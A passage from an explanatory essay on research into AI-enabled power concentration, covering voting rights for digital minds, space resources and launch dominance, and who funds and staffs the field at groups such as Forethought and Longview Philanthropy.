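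Voting rights are more difficult. If a million digital citizens doubled their number every month, they would outnumber 100 million human voters within seven months. Forethought's coalition plan avoids this by fixing each country's votes in advance, but it doesn't address elections within a country. MacAskill's temporary commitments don't solve the problem either, because AI systems granted the vote for 20 years could vote on its renewal. Welfare protections would be much easier to revise, so a legislature could reasonably start with those.

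The legal questions reflect a disagreement about who should inherit the future. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse described some people as wanting a recognisably human future and others as hoping for worthy successors with very different values. Both groups want to prevent obvious catastrophes, but they would disagree about whether a flourishing society run by AI was a success. A constitution that gave digital minds a permanent majority would settle the question.

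### Space resources and launch capacity

Dafoe's agenda has no heading on space, so this theme is new. MacAskill gives two reasons to take it seriously. One is that almost all the resources people could ever use are outside the solar system, and the first rules for dividing them might last. The other is that, much sooner, a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could use resources inside the solar system to outgrow everyone else without fighting them.

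The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. A country that captured 0.001% of that output would have 10,000 times the energy of all the sunlight reaching Earth. Rivals limited to Earth could not match that, however efficient they became.

According to MacAskill, it is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the Outer Space Treaty. A 2015 American law lets citizens and companies own what they extract from asteroids and the Moon. He suggests that limits could take effect only once an intelligence explosion had begun, or once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. A new treaty could also require international agreement before anyone claims resources outside the solar system. This clause might meet little resistance because hardly anyone expects to need it soon.

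The same lack of interest could make the clause worthless. A country that gave up nothing by signing a treaty has little reason to obey it once obeying means giving up an enormous advantage. The review of MacAskill's series adds that a superintelligent AI might help people write better treaties later. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse agreed that binding space treaties probably wouldn't hold. He still thought the subject deserved research, partly because satellites and orbital data centres could affect the race to AGI, and because automated industry could bring large-scale expansion within decades.

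Launch capacity is the more immediate problem. In a Forethought podcast from November 10, 2026, Davidson and the space researcher Avi Parrack discussed why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket flies regularly. The United States could then place interceptors in orbit as part of Golden Dome, its planned missile defence, and perhaps stop rivals from reaching space. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking satellites, blinding them with lasers from the ground, or striking launch sites. Davidson and Parrack also discussed whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expected the United States to build that capability but not to use it.

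A large American lead in space might make up for a Chinese lead in factories on Earth, and it could strengthen America's position in a deal with China even if no space race took place. It could also make a deal harder to reach, because China's nuclear deterrent depends on missiles that pass through space. If Beijing believed that orbital interceptors could stop those missiles, it would have a reason to act before the interceptors were in place.

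Moorhouse said in the thread that Forethought was running a research programme on space, though he didn't think the subject should become the next big cause for people trying to do the most good. By November, Forethought was describing Parrack as a former researcher. Even if the programme continues, losing one researcher can remove much of the expertise in a field this small.

### Who does the research and who pays for it

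Someone who works on extreme power concentration, and who was trying to recruit more researchers, guessed in August 2026 that perhaps a dozen people worked on it full-time. Most of the work was at Forethought and two smaller groups, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI. GovAI alone had almost a dozen people in its early years. The count depends on how broadly the subject is defined. Longview Philanthropy calls the field nascent but says most of its twelve areas already have active research communities. Many people study surveillance or autonomous weapons, for instance, but few of them ask what happens when a government no longer needs human officials.

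Funding for work on power concentration predates the coup report. The Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* offered up to $4 million, with a first round of reviews in July 2024. It funded 13 projects, an average of about $300,000 each if it spent the full amount. Some grants went to journalists investigating AI companies' political influence, and one paid for a study of how antitrust agencies should weigh national security. Longview Philanthropy expected to make grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months, with larger renewals possible. By the test above, power concentration is no longer neglected, although much of the work may stop if the grants aren't renewed.

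The funders and researchers are closely connected. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy General Support (October 2024)* (2024) records a recommended grant of about $15.2 million for Longview's running costs. Open Philanthropy had earlier employed Davidson. The philosopher Crary (2023), who was criticising longtermism, described MacAskill as an adviser to Longview. Longtermism is the view that effects on the distant future should weigh heavily in decisions now, and Crary endorsed the complaint that it indulges wealthy donors' techno-utopian fantasies while ignoring where their money came from.

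That complaint has some merit when applied to research on settling the galaxy, but it fits the work on coups badly, because a donor looking for flattery would be unlikely to pay for reports that treat technology executives as possible plotters. Moorhouse also said in the discussion thread that his views on what Forethought should work on rarely depend on longtermism, since most of its topics could matter enormously within people's lifetimes.

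Funding probably shapes the research more through the assumptions applicants have to accept. The Future of Life Institute warned that proposals dismissing rapid AI progress would probably not be compelling. Longview Philanthropy asked applicants to consider, at a minimum, what happens if current trends continue through the decade. These conditions are sensible for funders who expect rapid change, but a researcher who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor would struggle to meet them. The published work may therefore suggest more agreement about the speed of progress than there is among experts.

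Longview Philanthropy also asked for a tight focus on AI-enabled concentration of power rather than existing inequalities. It planned to concentrate on democracies in its work on government use of AI, because it thought authoritarian governments would be much harder to influence. But nonplus considers an autocracy getting ahead in AI one of the two most likely routes to extreme power concentration, and the call contains little that would prevent this apart from encouraging democracies to build more data centres. Concentrating on democracies may still be the best use of limited money.

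A reader in the discussion thread asked how Forethought avoids an epistemic bubble, in which people mostly hear views they already share. Some of the most useful objections have come from outside its circle. Gunitsky and Schneier pointed out that dictators would depend on engineers, and Steckler pointed out that armies are full of equipment no AI can operate. Grants for political scientists, soldiers and economists to challenge the main arguments would be a cheap way to get more such objections.

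The same connections make "revival" a slightly misleading word, because many of the people never left the subject, even though most of the field turned its attention elsewhere. In the acknowledgements to his 2018 agenda, Dafoe thanked Hadshar, Ord, Shulman and O'Keefe, who all later wrote about intelligence explosions, lock-in, coups or law-following AI. He also thanked Amodei, whose company METR assessed in 2026. Dafoe himself now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In 2023, at the height of the turn to regulation, the literature review *Advanced AI governance* still covered the possible forms, development paths and timelines of advanced AI. "Revival" also doesn't fit research on poorer countries or the votes of digital minds, because there was never much of it.
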